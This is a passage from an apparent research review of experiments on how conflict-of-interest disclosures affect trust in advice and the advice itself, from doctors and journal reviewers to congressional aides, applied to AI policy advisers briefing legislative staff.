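The researchers told respondents at the start that the survey was about conflicts of interest. Respondents then read nine cases and, after each one, said how a new piece of information about the author changed their trust in the finding. They could naturally have concluded that a careful person should trust the finding less.

Barrios and colleagues told respondents the survey's purpose because they would have guessed it anyway. They argue that telling them could even have made the effect look smaller, since people who expect a conflict trust the finding less from the start. They also found no significant difference in answers based on where in the survey a case appeared. But everyone knew the purpose before the first case, so this check can't show how people would have answered without knowing it.

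Only 18 percent of the selected economists and 8 percent of those on the mailing list responded, and economists who care about conflicts may have been more willing to take part. However, members of the public didn't know the topic when they accepted the invitation, and their trust fell by about as much as the economists' in the two science cases.

In January 2026 the same team added a second, better experiment to its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (2023). Each person will see only one case, either the finding alone or the finding with a disclosure, and the researchers will compare the average trust of the two groups. Participants therefore won't have to say how a disclosure changed their minds. The team plans to recruit 20,878 Americans and registered an end date of March 2026, but it doesn't seem to have published any results yet.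 If trust falls by much less than 28 percent in this version, the original design probably exaggerated the effect.

### Doctors and journal reviewers

In a 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American internists each read three abstracts about invented drugs, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. The abstracts described trials of high, medium or low quality. Each named a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, as the funder, or didn't mention funding.

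The doctors recognized the weaker trials, but they also found industry-funded trials less credible than others of the same quality. Barrios and colleagues summarize the result as doctors being half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry rather than the NIH had funded the trial. The original study seems to have compared odds, in which case the share of willing doctors fell by less than half. According to NEJM Clinician, the lead author in the industry version also had financial ties to the company, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the funding from the effect of the author's ties.

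In two later experiments, researchers showed each doctor only one abstract and did not reveal what they were testing. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used 75 real abstracts of industry-funded drug trials and recruited 354 French general practitioners. The doctors' confidence in the conclusions was 0.4 points lower on a 0–10 scale when the abstract disclosed both the funder and the authors' interests. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect. The true fall could have been as much as 1.3 points.

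*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 395 Dutch psychiatrists each completed a survey about one of four versions of an abstract on an invented antipsychotic. Average credibility was 4.64 out of 10 when the abstract disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The same psychiatrists gave an average score of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results. They evidently believed that funding matters in general but didn't apply this belief to the abstract they read. They did, however, find the abstract less credible when the new drug beat the existing one.

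John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, tested disclosure on peer reviewers doing their normal work. For more than three years, the journal Annals of Emergency Medicine sent authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures to about half of its reviewers, chosen at random, and withheld them from the rest. The main comparison covered 888 manuscripts that had at least one reviewer in each group.

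Disclosure didn't lower the scores that reviewers gave manuscripts with conflicts. Reviewers who saw the disclosure gave an average of 2.96 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.85. Allowing for chance, the result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.05 points. Most reviewers remembered seeing the disclosure, and reviewers generally believed they could correct for conflicts they knew about. But 81 percent of those asked said the disclosure had not affected their written report at all.

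Many of the conflicts may have looked harmless to reviewers. Of the manuscripts with conflicts, 22 percent reported commercial funding and 27 percent reported government funding. When asked whether the authors had significant conflicts, reviewers of these manuscripts gave an average rating of 2.11, where 5 meant "strongly agree." The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about serious conflicts. Scores barely differed for the 115 manuscripts with commercial funding either, but that group was too small to rule out a modest effect.

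| Experiment | Who judged | What each person saw | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrios and colleagues | Economists and the US public | Nine short cases, in a survey openly about conflicts | Trust fell by 28% |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | US internists | Three abstracts with different funders | Industry-funded trials seemed less credible |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | French general practitioners | One abstract, purpose hidden | No large effect |
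| Tijdink and colleagues | Dutch psychiatrists | One abstract, purpose hidden | No detectable effect |
| John and colleagues | Journal reviewers | Full manuscripts, as part of their normal work | No detectable effect |

People reacted to disclosure when they judged several cases in a row, but showed no clear reaction when they judged one abstract or reviewed papers as usual. John and colleagues suggest this is because disclosures stand out more when someone reads several in quick succession, and because doctors in a study know they are supposed to distrust industry funding. But the experiments also differed in the people, the material and the seriousness of the conflicts, so the number of cases may not fully explain the different results.

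Decisions made outside experiments also suggest a smaller effect. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leuz and colleagues of more than 17,000 articles in seven medical journals. Articles that disclosed industry ties were 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to appear in a list of important research for family doctors. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between economics papers with and without conflicts.

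A call to a legislative aide resembles the medical studies in some ways. The aide hears one adviser at a time, has the advice itself to think about, and isn't taking part in a survey about conflicts. But a journal reviewer can check a paper's methods, while an aide with no technical background may have little to judge the advice by except who is speaking. The aide may also hear about the same conflict from a rival group that wants it taken seriously. Experiments on officials test how aides respond to disclosure more directly than experiments on doctors or economists do.

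### When disclosure raises trust

Some people trust an adviser more after a disclosure. The Incidental Economist mentions studies in which patients had more trust in doctors who disclosed their financial interests. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (2018), Sah and colleagues found that readers could take a disclosed conflict as a sign of expertise, especially if they didn't think carefully about it.

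A legislative aide could easily mistake an AI researcher's disclosure for a recommendation. A researcher who says she used to consult for OpenAI has disclosed a possible conflict but also mentioned an impressive credential, and a busy aide may remember only the credential. If she adds that she still owns OpenAI shares and that the bill could affect their value, he is less likely to make that mistake.

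The public may also be warier of AI researchers than of economists or doctors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reported in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, largely because they were concerned about unintended consequences. Its survey measured general attitudes, so it can't show whether people would trust an AI scientist less after learning about her employer or funder. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same advice on AI policy and vary the employer or funder at random.

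### Early disclosure and later discovery

In almost every case, Barrios and colleagues told respondents that the author had disclosed the conflict, so that nobody would suspect deception. Their 28 percent figure therefore mostly reflects the loss of trust from an open conflict. They didn't test the common argument that advisers lose less trust by disclosing a conflict than by being found out later.

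The two exceptions were a company that tested homes for toxic substances after an industrial accident and was hired by the company responsible, and the economist who was seeking a board seat, a wish that authors rarely announce. Trust in him fell by 42 percent, compared with 36 percent for an economist who disclosed that a company had nominated him to its board immediately. The gap might reflect the lack of disclosure, but people may also distrust someone who is still trying to please a future employer more than someone who already has the job.

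Discovery of an undisclosed conflict probably damages trust more than disclosure does, because it gives people a reason to doubt the adviser's honesty as well as her independence. Even so, an adviser who cares only about being trusted on a single occasion can do better by staying silent. Suppose disclosure always reduces an aide's trust by 28 percent and discovery would destroy all of it. Silence would then preserve more trust on average if the chance of discovery were below 28 percent. If discovery reduced trust by only 56 percent, that threshold would rise to 50 percent.

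Private calls leave little evidence, so the chance of discovery on any one call may be small, but the overall risk grows for someone who advises often. If the chance were 5 percent per conversation, the chance of discovery at least once in ten conversations would be about 40 percent. Discovery could also hurt colleagues who had no part in the silence, and the adviser may not take that harm into account. According to Barrios and colleagues, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that some authors deliberately left conflicts out of their articles to protect their credibility and influence with policymakers. Those authors evidently thought silence was worth the risk, so a norm that relies on advisers' self-interest will probably fail in the cases where disclosure matters most.

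### Lower trust and better-calibrated trust

Disclosure helps when it brings an aide's trust closer to how reliable the advice is. An aide who becomes more suspicious of biased advice is better off, but one who rejects sound advice because of who paid for it is worse off. A survey that measures only the fall in trust can't distinguish between these cases, so even a reliable fall wouldn't show that disclosure helped.

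According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), doctors in an experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues doubted industry-funded trials even when the trials were large and well designed. This worried the researchers, who thought that quality should have mattered more than funding. The Incidental Economist replied that some extra doubt can be reasonable, because readers of an abstract can't see whether a company withheld data or left unfavorable studies unpublished. It is much harder to say how much extra doubt is right.

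Answering that requires knowing how biased conflicted research is. Barrios and colleagues reviewed 53 medical articles that compared studies with and without industry ties. Overall, the odds of a result that favored the sponsor were 1.39 times as high in studies with such ties. If half of independent studies favored the product, about 58 percent of industry-linked ones would. On the same assumption, the figure would be 56 percent for randomized trials and 96 percent for observational studies, though the observational estimate comes from a few small and varied comparisons.

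The researchers also compared their survey with work on central banks' purchases of bonds to support the economy. Every paper with a central bank employee among its authors found that these purchases significantly raised output, compared with half of the other papers. Under the team's statistical model, a well-informed reader's trust should fall by about 16 percent on learning that an author worked for a central bank. The survey case they considered most similar was the Justice Department's expert witness. Trust in that case fell by 8 percent when the disclosure didn't mention pay and 21 percent when it did, an average of 14.5 percent. The match is encouraging, but it depends on averaging the two versions and covers only one pair of conflicts, from different subjects.

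With the medical average, a gap of 8 percentage points, the same model and assumptions about how studies work imply that a conflicted study should be worth about 8 percent less than a clean one. Even the gap for observational studies would justify a discount of only about 31 percent, compared with the survey's 39 percent. These results suggest that people in the survey may have distrusted conflicted research more than they should have, but the calculation is rough because bias in economics may be worse than in medicine and can take forms that the model leaves out.

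Bias may not explain the whole gap between funded and independent studies. Companies may pay for trials of their most promising drugs, and central bank economists may have better data. In both cases, funded studies could reach favorable conclusions more often and still be right.

No comparable body of evidence exists for AI policy advice. To build one, researchers would have to collect advice on the same questions from people with different funders, then check who was right. This is feasible for a question such as how many companies have trained models above a certain size, but close to impossible for how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in the next 20 years, where an adviser's funding might matter most.

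The medical evidence gives an aide some guidance about where to be careful. Randomized trials follow a plan fixed in advance, which leaves researchers less room for choices that favor a sponsor, and the gap between funded and independent trials was small. An adviser's answer to a factual question is similar in that the aide can check it. Her view on whether a bill's testing requirements are too strict depends much more on judgment, so her funder's interests give the aide more reason to seek a second opinion on that view than to doubt her figures.

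## Experiments on how legislators' staff and civil servants judge sources

Officials judge advice partly by who gives it. In experiments, congressional aides were less willing to back a request when the evidence came from a think tank on the other political side, and Canadian civil servants found the same research more credible under a university's name. But none of the experiments tested the kind of disclosure in the hypothetical case, where an aide already knows who the researcher is and then learns who funds her.

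### Whose evidence congressional aides use

Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022), in *More than Mere Access*, report a vignette experiment on 436 congressional staff. Each aide read about one invented request for a meeting, and the researchers varied three parts of it at random:

- The person asking was a constituent, a donor to the member's campaign, a lobbyist for a national consumer group or a lobbyist for a large national business.
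- The person wanted the office either to propose a new bill or to stop an existing one.
- The person offered either a poll showing local support or evidence that the proposal would help local jobs. The jobs evidence came from the person's own analysis, a center-left think tank or a center-right think tank.

Aides then rated, on five-point scales, how likely they would be to take the meeting, to use the information, and to side with the person when advising their boss. The researchers asked about all three because a meeting requires very little of an office. About 70 percent of aides said they would probably take the meeting. Roughly half of those would also use the information, and 29 percent of that half would side with the person.

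Donors and lobbyists were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting. *Outsourced Congress* (Furnas, 2020), a dissertation that covers the experiment in more detail, reports that aides were also less willing to use information from a donor, by 0.44 points on the five-point scale. Most of that drop came from aides in Democratic offices.

The think tank's politics mattered more when aides had to take a side. The table converts the dissertation's results to points on the five-point scale and compares each think tank with the local poll.

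| Office and source of evidence | Take the meeting | Use the information | Side with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic office, center-left think tank | −0.09 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Democratic office, center-right think tank | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.48 |
| Republican office, center-right think tank | +0.07 | +0.33 | +0.24 |
| Republican office, center-left think tank | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.43 |

Only the two large drops in the last column are statistically significant. These figures support a penalty for evidence from the other side more strongly than a bonus for evidence from an aide's own side, although the published article emphasizes the bonus. The vignette did not suggest that the two think tanks had reached different conclusions, so aides were reacting only to the label.

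Aides in both parties also thought that someone with evidence from a think tank on the aides' own side represented local opinion better than someone with a poll of local voters. Aides may be poor judges of local opinion in general, since a separate survey by Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes found that senior congressional staff systematically misjudged what constituents wanted.

Only 5.2 percent of the 8,485 people the team emailed took the survey, so the team averaged across combinations of person, request and evidence instead of comparing them individually as planned. The results also rely on aides' own reports of what they would do, and some may not have wanted to admit that donors get special treatment. The design reduces this second problem, because each aide saw only one request and couldn't tell that other aides were reading about a different kind of person.

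In an exploratory analysis, aides in members' personal offices were more willing to use evidence from their own side's think tanks, but the researchers found no such preference among the 140 committee and leadership staff. That might reflect committee staff's greater expertise, though the group was small. The result matters for AI bills because committee staff often draft them.

### When aides can also see what a report recommends

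Aides can judge a memo by its content as well as its author. In a 2019 survey of 355 congressional staff, Furnas asked aides to choose between two invented white papers on drug prices, and then between two on the minimum wage. Each paper had a one-sentence summary, either liberal or conservative, and the name of a real think tank. Furnas matched names and summaries at random, so the conservative Heritage Foundation sometimes appeared to favor government price-setting.

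Aides were about 22 percentage points more likely to choose a paper whose content matched their party's politics, and about 24 points more likely to choose one from a think tank on their side. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Aides evidently read the summaries, but the think tank's name still influenced their choices.

Some organizations appealed to aides of both parties. Republican aides chose papers from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning group known for rigorous work, more than half the time. Aides of both parties gave similar ratings to the R Street Institute, a moderate center-right group. An AI safety institute could perhaps earn a similar reputation, but an aide who has never heard of it may look for other signs of its politics, such as its main funder. If that funder is known for supporting one party, disclosure could lead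 an aide in the other party to discount the advice for political reasons, whether or not the funding had biased it.

An aide's own politics seem to matter more than the legislator's. In the 2017 survey, aides' ideology explained about 15 percent of the variation in their trust in university researchers, while their bosses' ideology explained about 1 percent. More conservative aides trusted these researchers less. An adviser who knows only a senator's voting record may therefore misjudge how the senator's aide will receive her.

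### When offices learn that visitors are donors

Another experiment tested how offices responded to real requests. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group campaigning in summer 2013 for a bill to ban a chemical. CREDO asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members, who had all given money to political campaigns.

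The researchers sorted similar offices into groups of three and randomly chose one office in each group. CREDO described the visitors as "local campaign donors" in its email to that office and as "local constituents" in its emails to the other two. The emails were otherwise identical. In each one, CREDO asked to meet the member of Congress or, failing that, a senior aide, and didn't say whether the visitors had donated to that member.

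| Most senior person the office offered | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label had little or no effect on whether the visitors got a meeting, since the gap in the last row could be due to chance. It had a large effect on whom they met. Eight of the 64 offices in the donor group offered a meeting with a chief of staff or member of Congress, compared with three of the 127 others. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but its true size is uncertain because so few offices offered meetings with senior people.

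Offices may have hoped for donations, but they may also have thought donors knew or cared more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman couldn't separate these explanations. They also couldn't tell whether better access changed policy, because only nine members cosponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing financial disclosure, because the visitors were the same kind of people in both groups and only the information about their money differed. But that information was about their donations to politicians, whereas an AI researcher would be disclosing what her employer had received. The result still suggests a risk in disclosing a rich funder. If the hypothetical researcher told a chief of staff that a billionaire's foundation paid for her work, the office might become more eager to meet her in the hope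 of meeting the billionaire later.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree about donors

Furnas and colleagues surveyed aides on whether they would take a meeting themselves and found that donors had no advantage. Kalla and Broockman's field experiment had mostly consistent results, although it is often cited as evidence that donors do have an advantage in getting a meeting. The donor label made no clear difference to whether an office agreed to meet. The advantage appeared only in the seniority of the person who came, which the survey did not measure.

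The typical survey respondent was also a legislative assistant in their late twenties. Furnas points out that the chief of staff usually deals with an office's political supporters, so junior aides could truthfully say they give donors no priority even if their chief of staff does.

Two other differences may have contributed. CREDO's visitors were always constituents, and the label added that they were donors. The survey compared a constituent with a donor who might have lived anywhere, so the donor may have lacked the advantage of being local. Offices in the field experiment also committed real time, while aides in the survey only said what they would do. Where the results conflict, the field experiment is better evidence of how offices treat donors. The survey is more useful on evidence from think tanks, which CREDO's emails didn't mention.

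### Canadian civil servants and the university name

Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, tested how much the named source of policy research affects its credibility. Public servants in British Columbia read several policy studies and rated how credible they were. Half of them saw the same texts attributed to different authors, according to UBC Okanagan's *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), a university press release. Many rated a study as more credible when it appeared to come from a university than from a think tank or advocacy group. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) describes a later experiment that repeated and expanded this one.

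In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein warned that think tank reports "may hit a brick wall in government," even when the media cover them widely. The text was identical in these experiments, so readers were giving some authors too much credit or others too little. Still, a preference for universities can be reasonable when a reader has no time to check a study's methods, because academic work goes through outside review more often than think tank reports do.

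An AI researcher who is a professor and also works part-time for a policy institute could sign a memo with either title. These civil servants would probably find the memo more credible with the university title, but an aide who read it would then not learn about the institute or its funders.

The result may not apply to Congress, because civil servants are supposed to serve governments of any party, while congressional aides work for partisan politicians and many are partisans themselves. Since conservative aides in the 2017 survey trusted university researchers less, a professor's title might help less in some Republican offices than it did in British Columbia.

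### Less trust without less influence

An official can distrust a source and still follow its advice. For *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz surveyed about 300 Chilean politicians in 2022, from local councilors to members of the national congress. They first rated, on a seven-point scale, how much a politician like themselves would trust each of six sources. Academics and a government environmental agency averaged 5.5. The four interest groups averaged 4.3, and the lowest-rated of them, the association of private banks, averaged 3.6.

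The politicians then read short briefs on three invented policies, covering housing density, nuclear energy and working conditions in banks. Each brief listed benefits and drawbacks, and Cruz varied who had pointed out the drawbacks. If politicians discount sources they distrust, a warning from an academic should have lowered their opinion of a policy more than the same warning from an interest group.

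That didn't clearly happen. Politicians gave the housing policy 5.5 out of 10 when an academic had criticized it and 5.4 when a housing association had. They gave the nuclear policy 3.8 when the criticism came from the government agency and 4.3 when it came from Oceana, an environmental group. That gap is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance. In the third brief, the critic was either the bank association or a bank workers' union, and the difference could again be due to chance.

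The experiment split about 300 people between two versions of each brief, so it could have missed a modest effect. The briefs were also short, and nobody had to act on them. Still, the politicians had rated these same sources minutes earlier, so they had good reason to notice the names. The Dutch psychiatrists in Tijdink and colleagues' experiment were similarly wary of industry funding in general but not of the abstract they read.

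The housing association didn't exist, but politicians gave it an average trust rating of 5.0, close to the government agency's 5.2 and well above those of the real interest groups. They seem to have given an unfamiliar group with a harmless name the benefit of the doubt. Many AI policy institutes are new and have neutral-sounding names, so an aide may trust them for the same reason until somebody explains who funds them.

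### From the aide to the legislator

An adviser's influence on an aide matters only if the aide can influence the legislator. Aides have many opportunities to do so because legislators often approve things they know little about. In 1971, for example, the Texas House unanimously passed a resolution praising Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control." The sponsor had introduced the resolution as a prank.

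*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) reports field experiments in a state legislature. In one, staff briefed randomly chosen legislators on bills, and Zelizer compared how often briefed and unbriefed legislators cosponsored them. Briefings increased cosponsorship on average. Zelizer attributes this to reduced uncertainty, since legislators hesitate to back a bill they don't understand. The effect was strongest for bills that fitted the legislator's ideology, so briefings seem to have worked more by getting sympathetic legislators to commit than by converting opponents.

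Legislators also followed colleagues they were close to, and a briefing combined with a colleague's example increased support by more than the two separate effects added together. An adviser's argument can therefore reach legislators who have never heard of her and probably don't know what she disclosed to the first aide.

*Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. An aide who takes an outside AI researcher for a neutral expert may give her advice something like the staffer's weight, but might see her as more like a lobbyist after learning about her funder. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

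### The missing experiment

These experiments either varied who the source was or involved telling offices that visitors had given money to campaigns. None kept the adviser and her employer the same while varying whether she revealed who paid for her work, and none concerned AI.

A suitable experiment would give legislative aides a one-page memo on a bill that requires developers to test AI models. The memo's author would work for an invented public charity, so that no aide already had an opinion of it. Half the aides would learn only her name and employer. The other half would also learn that one foundation provides most of the charity's budget and that the foundation's founder owns shares in an AI company. Each aide would read a single memo and learn the purpose of the study only afterwards, since people have reacted more strongly to conflicts of interest when they judged several cases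 in a row.

The memo's quality should vary too. Half of each group would get a sound memo, and half would get one with a mistake that independent experts had agreed beforehand was serious. If disclosure increased aides' doubts about the flawed memo more than about the sound one, it would be improving their judgment, whereas an equal increase would only make advisers less influential.

The researchers should record what aides do with the memo as well as asking whether they would use it. They could offer a second expert's memo on the same bill and record who opens it. They could also ask aides to write a two-sentence summary for the legislator and check whether it mentions the funder. These measures are worthwhile because, as the Chilean results show, trust ratings may predict little of what officials do next.

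Finding enough aides would be the main difficulty. With *n* aides in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is about 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers. In the 2017 survey, *s* was about one point on the five-point scale for using information. A study of 436 aides, or 218 per group, could therefore detect an average effect of disclosure of about 0.27 points. It would probably detect an effect as large as the 0.44-point fall for information from a donor, but could easily miss one as small as the falls of 0.23 and 0.15 points for a think tank on the other side.

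Testing whether disclosure affects flawed memos more than sound ones is harder. With the same 436 aides, researchers could detect only a difference of about half a point or more. Detecting a quarter-point difference would take roughly 1,740 aides. At the 2017 survey's response rate, researchers would have to invite more than 33,000 people, about four times as many as that survey did, so they would need to include staff from state legislatures.

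An institute that already advises legislators could also run a field experiment, as CREDO did. Its researchers could tell each office about their main funder either in the first email or at the start of the first call, with the timing chosen at random. The institute would then compare how many offices in each group replied, whom they sent to the call and whether they asked for a second opinion. This design couldn't compare disclosure with no disclosure at all, but every office would learn about the funder before receiving any advice.

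## Experiments on how disclosure changes the advice itself

If the researcher in the hypothetical case had to tell a Senate aide about the AI shares behind her funding, she might also change her advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure. But in a well-known laboratory experiment, advisers exaggerated more when their listeners knew about the conflict, and the listeners did worse. In some later experiments, reputation or the threat of a penalty reduced or removed this problem.

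### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants, undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, were either advisers or estimators for six rounds, with a new jar in each round:

1. An adviser examined the jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value.
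2. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and wrote down a guess.
3. The estimator earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing for a guess that was more than $5 off.

Some advisers earned money on the same terms as the estimators, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. The rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more, up to $5.50, the further the estimator's guess exceeded the jar's true value. Half of the estimators they advised saw a note in large bold type, just below the suggestion, explaining that the adviser profited from high guesses.

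The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per round | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

The advisers knew they were exaggerating. They also wrote down private estimates, which earned them a bonus if accurate. Their suggestions exceeded these estimates by $3.32 when the conflict of interest was hidden and by $7.10 when the estimator knew about it.

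Estimators seem to have discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the $4.00 rise in suggestions. Their guesses rose by about a third of that amount. The increase in errors is unlikely to be due to chance. The two changes in earnings are less certain, because both fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. People tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion could bring a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was only two cents below the true average, but estimators still did worse because their individual guesses were often far too high or far too low. When Cain recalculated earnings using unbiased advisers' estimates in place of the true values, estimators earned $2.42 with no conflict of interest, $1.89 with a hidden one and $1.42 with a disclosed one.

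A second experiment, with 261 people, largely avoided this flaw by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and in the last two rounds both learned the previous house's actual price. Advisers with a conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand. They suggested an average of $236,138 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they disclosed it, for houses that had sold for about $190,000. Estimators clearly discounted the advice more when the conflict was disclosed, but they still earned over a third less than when it was hidden, $0.87 a house instead of $1.37.

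### Why advisers exaggerated and listeners didn't correct for it

Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure gives advisers two reasons to exaggerate. One is moral licensing, in which an adviser feels less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The other is strategic, because an adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice can exaggerate to make up for it. Cain compares this to "yelling even louder" at people who are covering their ears. The coin-jar experiment couldn't separate these motives. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies of both.

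To correct for a conflict of interest, listeners need to know how much it has changed that adviser's advice, which a disclosure doesn't show. They also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment he ran with Moore in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Before answering, each student saw a figure 50 percent above or below the correct answer. Some students learned that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, and others learned that it was random. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

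An aide could have the same trouble with a probability. If a researcher tells him that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and then mentions her funder, he may lower the estimate to 15 percent with no good reason to choose 15 over 5.

### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which one stranger advised another on which of two prize lotteries to enter. Nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred lottery A. In the first experiment, advisers with a conflict of interest could enter a lottery themselves only if the person they advised chose B. The people being advised saw the full list of prizes, so they didn't need the adviser's expertise.

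Forty-two percent of choosers took the worse lottery when advisers hid the conflict, and 76 percent did when advisers disclosed it, even though disclosure seems to have reduced choosers' trust in the advice. After disclosure, choosers also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. In a second experiment with a top prize of $50, the share who took the worse lottery rose from 30 to 75 percent with disclosure.

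Sah and colleagues explain that a listener can take "I gain if you choose B" as a request for a favor. They call this the panhandler effect, after people who give to a beggar they would have crossed the street to avoid. Rejecting the advice after a disclosure can also look like a judgment on the adviser's motives rather than simple disagreement.

Three later experiments tested ways to reduce the pressure. All the choosers in the table knew about the conflict.

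| What the researchers changed | Chose the worse lottery: adviser disclosed, choice made in front of the adviser | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A written note disclosed the conflict instead of the adviser | 75% | 53% |
| A note disclosed it, and the chooser knew that the adviser knew | 77% | 60% |
| A note disclosed it, and the chooser knew that the adviser didn't know | 77% | 43% |
| The chooser could reconsider after the adviser left | 71% | 41% |
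| The chooser decided only after the adviser left | 71% | 42% |

Choosers reported about the same trust in the advice whether they heard about the conflict from a note or from the adviser. This is good evidence that social pressure caused the difference, not what choosers had learned about the adviser. But disclosure still affected choosers who decided in private, after the adviser had left. Of these, 42 percent took the worse lottery if they had heard about the conflict, compared with 12 percent if they hadn't.

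These experiments offer only mixed support for moral licensing. Disclosure did not significantly change how often advisers recommended the worse lottery, B, perhaps because most of them recommended it anyway. However, in the first experiment, advisers whose choosers took B could then pick either lottery for themselves. Only 33 percent of those who had hidden the conflict picked A, compared with 62 percent of those who had disclosed it. Sah and colleagues think the advisers who hid it picked B to persuade themselves that their advice had been honest, while the others felt no need to. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

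### Reputation, penalties and avoidable conflicts

In most of these experiments the adviser had little to lose. *Disclosing conflicts of interest* (Koch and Schmidt, 2010) repeated the original test and also found that disclosure could lead to more biased reports. But the effect shrank or reversed once participants had gained experience and had reputations to protect. The study also found that hiding conflicts could help reputations form, perhaps because good advice is more impressive without a warning.

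In Church and Kuang's *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, investors did better when they knew about a financial adviser's conflict and could also punish the adviser, even though punishing cost them money. A legislative office can penalize an adviser more easily, by no longer calling them for advice.

Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, got a less encouraging result. In their experiment, each adviser estimated the value of two jars of coins. Investors, who never saw the jars, used star ratings from earlier rounds to choose between two advisers, then picked a jar. Advisers earned 75 cents for each investor who chose them and another 50 cents if that investor picked jar A. Each investor then learned the value of the chosen jar and a rough value for the other, and rated the adviser.

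The ratings worked well while the conflict was hidden. Advisers didn't favor jar A, and an extra star made an investor about 32 percentage points more likely to choose an adviser. If investors knew about the 50-cent bonus, advisers valued the same jar 52 cents higher on average when it was jar A than when it was jar B. These investors were also about 10 percentage points more likely to pick jar A than investors who received the same estimates without the disclosure.

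This bias is small for jars worth about $18, and only 36 people acted as advisers. The 52-cent difference could plausibly be due to chance in the analysis that accounts for each adviser making many estimates. Deck and Tracy's experiment is therefore stronger evidence that reputation is valuable than that disclosure is harmful. It also helps explain why the house-price experiment turned out badly even though the pairs stayed together. Those estimators could learn that an adviser had misled them, but they couldn't replace the adviser or warn anyone else.

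Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts. *Nothing to Declare*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure could help if advisers were able to avoid the conflict. An AI researcher can turn down a consulting fee or sell her shares, and then truthfully tell an aide that she has neither. She has much less choice about her institute's main funder, because the field has few large funders.

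In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that many of the favorable experiments are unrealistic, arguing that disclosure works best when a laboratory makes it unusually clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The objection is fair, since an aide will rarely have such clear evidence. But a similar objection applies to the coin-jar experiment, whose advisers deliberately suggested values they didn't believe. An AI researcher is more likely to be sincere but give too much weight to the evidence that suits her side.

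### Laws that publish payments to doctors

Outside the laboratory, the closest evidence comes from US laws that make public the payments doctors receive from drug companies. Deck and Tracy summarize several studies of these laws, with mixed results:

- Guo and Sriram found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions for generic versions fell as well as those for branded drugs.
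- Guo and colleagues found that the federal law had little effect on the average payment. Companies instead paid more money to fewer doctors.
- Chen and colleagues found that in states that published payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less, while those who had accepted more than $100 received more.
- Rose and colleagues found that telling patients about their doctors' ties made them more aware of the ties, but didn't change their trust or whether they kept their appointments.

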